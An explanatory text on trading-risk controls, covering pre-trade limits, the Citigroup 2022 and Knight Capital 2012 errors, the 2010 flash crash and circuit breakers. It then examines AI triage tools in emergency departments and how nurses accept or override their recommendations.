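AI makes trading software harder to test. ESMA says firms should consider all the signals on which their software might act, including signals from systems that can respond differently to the same data. A test of such a system covers only some of what it might do in live trading. Pre-trade controls suit this problem fairly well because they apply to the order itself, regardless of how the firm arrived at it. A €5 million limit stops a €20 million order whether it comes from a neural network or a typing error. It does not stop an AI system from making a long series of bad trades, each within the limits, unless the firm also caps total losses or positions.

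### The US market access rule

The United States has a similar rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule is meant to limit the losses that brokers and dealers could suffer through their market access and to keep them within the law. The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires them to reject orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates.

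The EU lists specific controls, while the US rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to prevent these outcomes and leaves the method largely to the firm. According to SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a US firm must still be able to explain why it chose a threshold and how that threshold meaningfully limits its losses. The US rule covers both manual and computer-generated orders, but not ordinary futures contracts. The EU's five controls are compulsory for all financial instruments, but only in algorithmic trading. ESMA expects firms to have comparable checks on their other orders.

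The US rule also makes the broker's chief executive answerable for the controls, by requiring him or her to certify every year that they comply. Only the broker may adjust the financial limits, even if a customer's orders go directly to the exchange. The rule will probably change little. In June 2026 the SEC proposed rescinding other parts of its stock market rules but making conforming amendments to Rule 15c3-5, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC proposes landmark rollback of core regulation* (2026).

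FINRA has found that some firms set limits too high for their type of business, and that some lacked adequate procedures for approving temporary increases and reversing them afterwards.

### The Citigroup error of 2 May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the order screen's field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 stocks, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

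The trader checked the total, but the price feed for that part of the screen was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct value, but the trader did not look at them.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 as hard blocks and the rest as soft. The warning for the soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million was at the bottom of the list and gave no amount because of the missing price data. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings with one click. A final window then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

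| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The basket the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets stopped | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading program began to sell | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic checks suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

(The last amount is the FCA's own figure. Simple subtraction gives about $26 billion.)

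The program was designed to spread its sales over the day, so most of the remaining orders had not traded when the trader cancelled them at 09:10:30, nearly 14 minutes after selling began. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount.

Several people could have stopped the program sooner. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market, and they called other desks and read the news to find the cause. A separate monitoring team used software that had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. It emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled everything.

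The trader took about ten minutes to discover the mistake, at 09:07, when a risk report showed that the desk had sold far more than it had bought. Finding and cancelling the order took another three and a half minutes. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close, so even cancelling the order instantly at 09:07 would not have prevented that fall.

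Citigroup sold shares in 13 countries, including Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, and ESMA calls the event the "flash crash in the Nordics". The FCA says only that the fall in prices coincided with the sales. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. In May 2024 the FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. It was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised it.

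A single hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped this ordinary typing error. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and in 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The London desk had hard limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares for each order within a basket, but none for the basket as a whole. As with the sliced order, the limits applied to each order separately, so 291 orders worth $196 billion in total passed. Within two weeks, Citigroup gave the London desk a $4 billion basket limit and cut the limit on each order to $250 million.

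There had been signs that the soft blocks were weak. In August 2020 Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders had good reasons to override them. Three months later, a trader on the same desk closed a warning that turned out to matter, explaining that data problems often triggered it. The PRA also found that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them. In another part of the business, traders had changed a limit about 985 times in 14 months without knowing they needed approval.

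### What ESMA found in 2024

The crash led ESMA and national regulators to review how EU firms use pre-trade controls. They sent questionnaires to a sample of firms (ESMA, 2024). The review covered calibration, hard and soft blocks, credit and risk limits, governance, and the outsourcing of trading to countries outside the EU (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA and NCAs to coordinate supervisory activities on MiFID II pre-trade controls*, 2024).

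Most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading and risk management, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). The Finnish Financial Supervisory Authority's *Thematic assessment on pre-trade controls implemented by investment service providers* (2025) found that Finnish firms generally had the required controls, but that the compliance department appeared to have no role in them at some firms. At one firm, risk management was not involved either, so the traders also handled the limits and alerts.

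A questionnaire can establish that a firm has controls, but not whether they would stop a serious error. Citigroup had hard blocks, soft blocks and two monitoring teams, so it might have given reassuring answers on the morning of its mistake. To find the gap, someone would have had to send an extremely large test basket through the whole system and see how far it got.

### Limits in volatile markets

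Tight limits also block legitimate trades, especially when prices are moving fast. If a share falls 8% on bad news, a price collar of 5% around an earlier price will block reasonable orders, including those of market makers, when investors most need somebody to trade with. One of Citigroup's checks suspended trading in a share once the price had moved 5% from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, at the start of the COVID pandemic, staff raised this limit to 15% because markets had become volatile.

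Blocking an order can itself cause an error. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup's London subsidiary to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would offset each other. Both exceeded the exchange's limit of €20 million per order, and the exchange rejected them. Staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent 2 million shares of it to the exchange before the market closed. Without a matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million, according to the PRA.

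Serious errors are rare, so most of the orders that a tight limit blocks will be correct. If a firm sends a million orders a day and one of them is badly wrong, a limit that stops one in 10,000 correct orders will block about 100 of them for each error it could catch. This may still be worthwhile, since blocking a correct order usually leads to a delay or a missed trade, while the wrong order could cost the firm millions. But if staff have to examine all 100, alert fatigue is a risk here too.

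The objection is much weaker for limits on size than for limits on price. A volatile day can change what counts as a reasonable price within minutes, but it rarely justifies increasing an order from $58 million to $4 billion. Citigroup's New York limit was 69 times the size of the intended London order, high enough to allow most legitimate orders, and it would still have stopped the mistaken basket. Firms can therefore keep a generous hard limit on total size in all markets and use soft blocks for doubtful orders below it.

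Price limits need to change with the market, and the main danger is that nobody changes them back. Citigroup raised its threshold to 15% in March 2020 and did not review it for two years. During the May 2022 error, that check suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion, and the FCA concluded that a 5% threshold would have suspended more. For temporary increases in credit limits, FINRA recommends that firms document the approval and have a process for reversing the increase. If the March 2020 change had carried an expiry date, Citigroup would have had to decide whether it still needed the higher threshold.

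ESMA suggests that firms update their limits during the trading day where they can, using measurements of how their own orders affect the market. These measurements matter because a collar based only on the latest price will follow that price down even when the firm's own faulty orders are causing the fall. Citigroup's check avoided this by measuring from the price when each order arrived, but its threshold was too high to stop most of the selling.

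## Stopping or slowing trading once it goes wrong

When a faulty order gets past a firm's limits, someone has to notice and intervene while trading continues. The firm can cancel its orders, or an exchange can pause trading for everyone. Exchanges can also slow trading permanently, so that firms gain less from being fast.

### Monitoring inside the firm

A trader may be reluctant to switch off a profitable algorithm, which is one reason to have an independent risk function watch it as well. ESMA interprets independence strictly. It does not consider the head of a trading desk independent of the desk's traders, and it also rules out IT departments because they lack the powers and tools to challenge a trader.

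Under the European Commission's regulation, the monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds of the event that causes it. It must also alert staff when one of the firm's algorithms triggers an exchange's circuit breaker, a rule that pauses trading when prices move too far or too fast. Exchanges and regulators must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, and the firm must periodically test its contact procedures. ESMA adds that repeated soft blocks should alert the monitoring staff, so that the trader dismissing the warnings is not the only person who knows about them.

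After an alert, a firm can stop an algorithm from trading in one share, on one market or for one client. It can also switch the algorithm off entirely, cancel orders or withdraw from the market. ESMA expects firms to write down in advance what staff should do after different kinds of breach, in proportion to the disruption each could cause. A written procedure helps because someone with 20 seconds to act would struggle to devise a response.

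The most drastic response is the kill function, which cancels a firm's orders. The European Commission requires it to cover every exchange the firm uses and to be able to cancel some orders while leaving others in place. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Without this information, staff who see losses mounting can only cancel everything or let everything run. According to ESMA, a firm that uses another company's algorithm must be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

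### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a software error at the firm lasted about 45 minutes and cost it more than $460 million, an average of $170,000 a second. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

The New York Stock Exchange was launching a program for small investors' orders that day, and Knight had written new code for its order router, the software that splits parent orders into child orders and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once activated a feature called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the shares traded and determined when Power Peg stopped, and nobody tested Power Peg afterwards.

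Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, when the fault had not yet cost the firm any money. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

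When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth sent child orders continuously for each customer order it received, because it no longer had a working count of the shares already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, at a rate of about 1,500 trades a second.

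Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened but could not tell where they came from, because the account that held them also collected positions from other sources. The monitoring screen did not show the limits for each account, produced no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and lagged when trading was heavy.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any system that could block orders. By the end, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. These positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic $2 million limit could have stopped the router almost at once.

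Knight also had no procedure for such an incident. Its technology staff searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began running Power Peg too, which made the problem worse.

At the average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $6 million if it had stopped the router after 37 seconds, the time the trader in the earlier example took, and about $51 million if it had stopped it after five minutes. The real losses will not have built up so evenly, because the attempted repair sped up the orders and prices kept moving afterwards. Still, most of the damage probably came from Knight's choice to try to diagnose the fault before disconnecting the router. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning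 system.

Knight's trades also affected the prices other investors got, making some worse and others better than they otherwise would have been. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used weekend test data to generate live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. One trading group had a control that automatically shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a limit, so Knight knew how to build the kind of control its router lacked. The firm paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the market access rule, according to SEC (2013).

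### What a kill function leaves behind

A kill function does not reverse trades already made. Even if Knight had disconnected the router after five minutes, it would still have had to sell whatever the router had bought, at whatever price it could get.

Stopping can also create a new risk, even when the kill function works as intended. Suppose a market maker sells $10 million of an index fund, and its program starts buying $10 million of index futures as a hedge, so that a rise in the market will not cost the firm money. If staff use the kill function when the program has bought only $4 million of futures, the firm has $6 million unhedged, and a 3% rise in the market costs it $180,000.

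The European Commission's regulation refers to an "orderly withdrawal" from the market where necessary. A firm may do better to stop the algorithm that is opening new positions and leave its hedging program running, if staff can tell the two apart. At Knight, nobody knew which program was at fault, so stopping everything would have been safer.

If many market makers withdraw at once, each to protect itself, their withdrawal can do more damage than the event that prompted it, as happened in the US stock market in 2010.

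### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices were already down more than 4%, partly because of fears about European government debt. They then fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, published the official account that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

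At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". In an earlier sale of this size, the company had used a mixture of manual trading and several algorithms, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time the sale took 20 minutes.

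Selling in proportion to volume makes sense if heavy trading means that there are many buyers, but on 6 May it didn't mean that. High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The 9% rule required selling about 2,400 more contracts in response to that burst alone.

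By 2:45:28 the E-mini had lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and the buy orders left in the book had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the CME then paused trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the safeguard pauses trading when a chain of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level, would push the price outside a preset range. For the E-mini this range was 6 index points in either direction, or a little over half a percent. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction like the one it holds each morning.

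Prices stabilized and soon began to rise. The fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts while prices were falling before the pause. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, while prices were rising, which suggests that the disappearance of buyers mattered at least as much as the size of the sale.

For individual shares, the worst came later. Many market makers' systems had paused automatically when prices passed preset thresholds. Before restarting them, staff had to work out whether the price data were wrong, how much money the firm had lost and whether exchanges would later cancel some of the trades. Some firms then offered to trade less or at worse prices, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others went back to trading by hand but had to concentrate on a few securities because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

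Some shares then had no real buyers, so sell orders traded against stub quotes, which are prices far from the market that market makers post only to satisfy a duty to quote. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) recount in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* that shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 p.m.

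### The dispute over causes

CME Group, which owns the exchange, rejected the finding that its futures contract had set off the crash. According to *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions* (2010), it described the sale as a genuine hedge by a manager with a $75 billion portfolio. CME had an interest in that view, and a genuine hedge can still disrupt a market. IFM (2011), published by the Institute for Financial Markets, reports that adjusted trading volume in the E-mini rose to eight times that of the main S&P 500 fund just after 2:45, which most traders took as a clear sign that futures were driving share prices.

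In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders while intending to cancel them. According to the CFTC's complaint, quoted in Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, his activity "directly contributed" to the crash. Aldrich and colleagues tested this claim against order book data recorded to the millisecond. They found that sell orders had piled up in the hour before the crash, but far from the current price, where such imbalances have little or no relationship with later price movements. They judged it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash and found the official explanation consistent with the data. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea does not settle what caused the crash.

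High-frequency traders are also often suspected of causing the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues compared trading during the crash with the previous three days and found that the relationship between holdings and prices had changed for slower market makers but not for high-frequency traders. The two groups' combined net position never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 even if they had all stayed in the market. The crash may therefore have required only a very large order and traders behaving much as usual, without any malfunction.

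Arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller to buyers in other markets by buying where the seller is pushing prices down and reselling elsewhere. In a further explanation of the crash, Menkveld (2017) argues that these links weakened on 6 May and left the seller dependent on the buyers in one market. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, which he wrote with Yueshen, makes this case and calls the evidence "suggestive".

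It is also unclear whether the five-second pause caused the recovery. The official report says it relieved the pressure to sell and gave buyers time to return. But Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in the main S&P 500 fund had been reaching investors later and later since the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. The labelling began shortly after the pause, so their effects are hard to separate. The official report does not regard data delays as a primary cause, and Aldrich and colleagues call their finding preliminary. They also say the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not enough by itself.

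If researchers with complete records still disagreed years later, no supervisor could have diagnosed the crash in four and a half minutes. A circuit breaker helps in such cases because it depends only on prices, so the exchange can stop trading before anyone knows the cause.

### How circuit breakers work today

The US already had market-wide circuit breakers on 6 May 2010, but they did not halt trading. The lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and after 2:30 p.m. a fall of that size would not have halted trading.

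Within weeks, exchanges proposed a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 stock whose price moved more than 10% in five minutes. The SEC's chair told Congress that the pause would give more buyers and sellers time to enter the market and reach a reasonable price. But such a pause begins only after a trade at a bad price, so one mistaken trade can halt trading in a healthy stock. Price bands, which began replacing these pauses in 2013, prevent trades at bad prices.

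Suppose a large company's shares have traded at an average of $100 over the past five minutes. A 5% band around that price bars trades below $95 or above $105. If sellers are offering shares at $95 and no buyer accepts within 15 seconds, the exchange where the stock is listed pauses trading for five minutes, then reopens it with an auction. The band moves with the average price, so a stock can still fall a long way, but more slowly.

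| US circuit breaker | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Price band for S&P 500 and Russell 1000 stocks above $3 | 5% from the average price of the past five minutes (10% in the last 25 minutes of the day) | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the price is stuck at its edge for 15 seconds |
| Price band for most other stocks above $3 | 10% from the same average | The same |
| Market-wide, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. | All share trading stops for 15 minutes |
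| Market-wide, level 2 | S&P 500 falls 13% before 3:25 p.m. | All share trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20% at any time | Trading ends for the day |

Stocks at or below $3 have wider bands. In the EU, exchanges must also be able to halt trading, but each sets its own thresholds.

Price bands would have prevented the one-cent trades of 2010, and the market's fall that afternoon would have crossed today's 7% threshold. Pauses of different lengths suit different responses. In five seconds, programs can reset and a few new orders can arrive, but almost nobody can investigate. Five minutes is enough to check a data feed or find an erroneous order. In fifteen minutes, managers can consult each other, raise cash and decide whether to keep trading.

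### Whether halts calm markets

Critics argue that a circuit breaker can cause the fall it is meant to stop. Suppose the market is down 6.5% and a fund has to sell shares today to repay investors. If trading stops at 7%, the fund may be unable to sell in time, so it sells now, and its sale pushes the market closer to 7%. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) derives it from a mathematical model in which a breaker lowers prices, makes them more volatile and raises the chance that the market reaches the threshold.

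On 1 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped share trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved 5% and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5%, and within a few minutes of trading resuming, the fall reached 7%. On 7 January the index hit both limits even faster, and the market closed after about a quarter of an hour of actual trading. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening and said it had produced a magnet effect.

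The design made this likely because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so investors who came back after the first halt had good reason to sell before the second one locked them in. Worries about a weakening currency and the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders also contributed to the fall. Chinese shares fell by more than 5% again on 11 January and on 26 January, when no breaker was in place.

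The US experience in March 2020 was better. As the COVID pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The index did not reach the second threshold, a 13% fall, on any of these days, although it closed 12% down on 16 March. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But its members had helped to design and run the system, and nobody can know how those four days would have gone without the halts. Still, the gap between the first two US thresholds is three times as wide as China's was, which gives investors less reason to rush after a first halt.

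On 4 April 2025, after the US announced new tariffs, the S&P 500 fell 6.0% without reaching the 7% threshold for a trading halt. If thresholds strongly attracted prices, a halt would have been likely that day, though a single day cannot rule out a weaker effect. The following Monday, South Korea's exchange used a narrower measure, suspending automated sell programs for five minutes while other trading continued, so investors could still sell by hand.

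Halts in some securities can also disrupt trading in others. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 five-minute pauses in 471 stocks and funds. Market makers in index funds rely on the prices of the shares a fund holds to value the fund and hedge their trades. When many of those shares were not trading, market makers could do neither reliably, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

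Similarly, in 2010 the CME pause protected futures while shares of individual companies kept falling. Aldrich and colleagues identify coordination between exchanges as a topic for research. A market-wide pause avoids this problem, but it also stops investors who have found nothing wrong and need to trade.

### Speed bumps and batch auctions

Some economists would rather change ordinary trading so that firms have less reason to race. The London races described earlier made up about a fifth of all trading in the stocks involved. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that eliminating such races would narrow spreads and so cut investors' trading costs by 17%.

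Kirilenko and colleagues found signs of the same behavior in the E-mini. On the three days before the flash crash, prices rose in the second after high-frequency traders bought more than they sold. This fits the theory that the fastest firms buy from market makers who have not yet updated their prices.

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders. If it delays every message equally, it does not change which one arrives first. In the earlier example, where a market maker offers a share at $10.02 when news has made it worth $10.10, a delay of 350 microseconds holds up the market maker's cancellation just as long as the faster firm's purchase. IEX addresses this by adjusting the prices of certain orders itself, without the delay, so they are no longer stale when the purchase arrives.

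Other exchanges have tried to delay only the orders that would trade immediately, which gives market makers extra time to cancel their quotes. Critics object that market makers could then advertise prices and withdraw them whenever somebody tries to accept. An ordinary investor would see an offer at $10.02, try to buy and get nothing. In 2020 the SEC rejected a proposal from the exchange operator Cboe for a four-millisecond delay of this kind.

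Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed a more fundamental change, the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then matches them all at a single price. In the example, the market maker has until the end of the interval to cancel the $10.02 offer. A market maker who is 100 microseconds slower than its rivals is at a disadvantage only if the news arrives in the last 100 microseconds, which is 0.1% of the time. Even then, the market maker loses little. Arriving first no longer helps, so the fast firms that want the stale share have to outbid each other, which pushes the price towards $10.10.

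Delaying trades also creates risks. A firm that sells a fund and wants to hedge with futures has to wait for the auction to learn whether it has sold anything, and by then the futures price may have changed. It will probably charge investors for that risk. If Menkveld is right that weak links between markets made the flash crash worse, auctions that run at different times on different exchanges could weaken those links further. An exchange that uses auctions can also lose traders who want immediate execution to other exchanges. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had long matched orders in batches every few seconds, switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

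Neither remedy gives a person time to review an order. Batch auctions also would not have stopped Knight's router, whose unwanted orders would have gone through about 27,000 auctions in 45 minutes.

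## Triage scores that a nurse can accept or reject

Triage software usually recommends an urgency level and leaves the final choice to the nurse. To improve on the recommendation, the nurse needs to know what information the software uses and what it leaves out.

### From the patient's data to an urgency level

Researchers at Johns Hopkins and Yale have studied one such tool, TriageGO, in daily use. As Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, the nurse records the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and current medical problems. From these data, the tool estimates the patient's probabilities of needing critical care (defined as admission to intensive care or death in hospital), needing emergency surgery, and being admitted to the hospital.

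The tool uses a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. Each tree sorts patients with a series of questions, such as whether the heart rate is above 110, and gives an estimate based on earlier patients with the same answers. Each hospital has its own version.

If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery passes a threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. For everyone else, the chance of admission determines whether it recommends level 3, 4 or 5. The patients and figures below are invented. In these examples, a 5% risk of critical care or surgery leads to level 2 and a 20% risk to level 1. A 15% chance of admission separates level 3 from level 4, and a 5% chance separates level 4 from level 5.

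| Patient | Critical care | Emergency surgery | Admission | Recommended level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 72, breathless, low oxygen | 12% | 1% | 70% | 2 |
| Aged 45, abdominal pain, normal vital signs | 1% | 2% | 25% | 3 |
| Aged 30, fever and cough, normal oxygen | 0.5% | 0.1% | 8% | 4 |
| Aged 23, twisted ankle | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 5 |

The tool numbers its levels as ESI does, but levels 3 to 5 depend on the chance of admission instead of the kinds of resource a patient will need. A patient who needs a blood test and an X-ray but will almost certainly go home is level 3 under ESI and may be level 4 or 5 under the tool. The nurse and the tool can therefore disagree about such a patient without either being wrong.

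The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with a short written explanation. The explanation is based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the factors that produced it. Suppose the average patient has a 3% risk of needing critical care and this patient has a 9% risk. Low oxygen alone would raise the estimate from 3% to 6%, and age alone would raise it to 4%. Low oxygen therefore adds 3 percentage points if it is counted first and 5 if it is counted after age, an average of 4. Age adds 1 point if it is counted first and 3 if it is counted after low oxygen, an average of 2. The explanation would therefore list low oxygen as the main reason for the recommendation, followed by age.

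Such an explanation covers only the data in the tool. If the 45-year-old with abdominal pain is grey, sweating and doubled over, the nurse can see these signs, but the tool's inputs don't include them. Information missing from the tool is the best reason to override its score, and the nurse can raise this patient to level 2.

The triage level affects when a patient is seen, in what kind of room and by what kind of clinician, according to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's page *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*. Patients at levels 1 and 2 go straight to a clinician. Those at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast track, where staff can treat them quickly without a bed. Patients at level 3 typically wait longer. A patient wrongly placed at level 4 may therefore be seen quite soon, but in an area meant for minor problems.

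### TriageGO in three emergency departments

Taylor and colleagues published the main study of TriageGO in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They compared the six months before TriageGO was introduced with the six months after at three emergency departments in one health system in the northeastern United States, covering 174,648 visits in total. The table uses figures from Levin and colleagues, with the share for levels 1 and 2 calculated by subtraction.

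| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median time in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

*What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article that quotes the paper at length, reports that nurses using the tool identified more of the patients who went on to need critical care. They also placed a smaller share of patients at levels 1 and 2, so the improvement did not come from rating more people as urgent.

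The sickest patients gained the most time, reaching critical care more than two hours sooner than before. The median stay for all patients fell by 19 minutes, and Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 of those minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences between the two periods.

Much of the improvement in speed probably came from moving patients out of level 3 and into the fast track. Older patients became more common at the urgent levels, while younger patients and those with chest pain became more common at the less urgent levels. ESI puts a possible heart attack at level 2, so a nurse who accepts a less urgent level for a patient with chest pain is relying heavily on the tool's estimate. If that estimate is wrong, the patient is undertriaged. A hospital that introduces such a tool should check these patients' records first.

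### What a before-and-after study cannot show

Taylor and colleagues did not randomly assign the tool to nurses or patients, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed to the results. The first department began using TriageGO in May 2021 and the last in April 2023, so one event, such as a wave of COVID, is unlikely to explain the results at all three. But at both the first and last departments, the six months before the tool was introduced were mostly autumn and winter, and the six months after were mostly spring and summer. Emergency departments see different illnesses in winter, and the researchers name seasonal trends as a limitation.

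Excluding patients who left early, the departments handled 9.6% more visits after the change, and Levin and colleagues credit the tool with creating the capacity. But they assume in their economic model that a full department provides a constant number of hours of care. Under that assumption, cutting 15.6 minutes from a 311-minute stay makes room for only about 5% more visits. The rest of the increase probably had other causes, such as patients returning after the pandemic.

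The extra visits helped raise revenue by $15.4 million. Levin and colleagues estimate that the hospitals' margin grew by $12.6 million if most of their costs are fixed, but by only $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. Some of the researchers work for the Danaher group, which sells the tool. The team acknowledges that any remaining confounding would affect its financial figures too.

The study also did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, so it cannot show whether better triage saved lives or prevented complications. A trial could show more if departments started using the tool on randomly chosen dates and researchers compared deaths and complications as well as waiting times.

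### Nurses who agree with the tool and nurses who do not

Nurses had to state whether they agreed with TriageGO's triage level before assigning their own. Taylor and colleagues grouped the nurses by how often they agreed. Nurses who often agreed generally did better than the tool alone, while those who seldom agreed always did worse.

The nurses in the first group outperformed the tool, so their few overrides must have corrected more errors than they introduced. In the other group, overrides did more harm than good, so whether review helped depended on the nurse.

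Telling nurses to override less would probably have reduced errors among those who seldom agreed with the tool. But Taylor and colleagues point out that the nurses who agreed often may have been better clinicians, who would have reached the same triage levels without the tool and knew when to depart from it. Telling weaker nurses to agree more would not give them that skill. It would also discourage overrides based on something only the nurse can see, and a high rate of agreement can indicate automation bias.

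Hospitals could judge overrides by their results instead, but they would need a lot of data. Suppose a nurse triages 3,000 patients a year and overrides the tool for 10% of them, and 2% of patients turn out to be critically ill. Only about six of the 300 overrides would involve a critically ill patient, too few to assess one nurse. A hospital could still combine overrides from the whole department to learn, for example, whether nurses are usually right when they raise the triage level of a patient with abdominal pain.

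### When the nurse's prediction adds nothing

Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, tested whether a nurse's judgment improves a model's predictions. For 46,912 visits in September and October 2024, 574 triage nurses at six emergency departments of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York recorded, at the end of triage, whether they expected the hospital to admit the patient.

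The researchers compared these answers with those of a model that averages the outputs of two others. One, XGBoost, builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it, and used data such as age, vital signs and medical history. The other, a language model trained on clinical text, processed the nurses' triage notes. The data came from the hospitals' records of 1.8 million visits since 2019.

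The table converts the results into numbers per 1,000 patients. In it, the model predicts admission whenever it estimates a probability of at least 30%. The reported rates imply that the hospitals admitted about 195 of every 1,000.

| Per 1,000 patients | Nurses | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions predicted correctly | 126 | 138 |
| Admissions missed | 69 | 57 |
| Patients wrongly expected to be admitted | 115 | 90 |
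| Accuracy | 81.6% | 85.4% |

Accuracy alone is a poor guide here because four out of five patients went home. A program that predicted "not admitted" for everyone would have been about 80% accurate but would have missed every admission. The model's advantage is clearer in the other rows, which show that it found more of the admissions with fewer false alarms.

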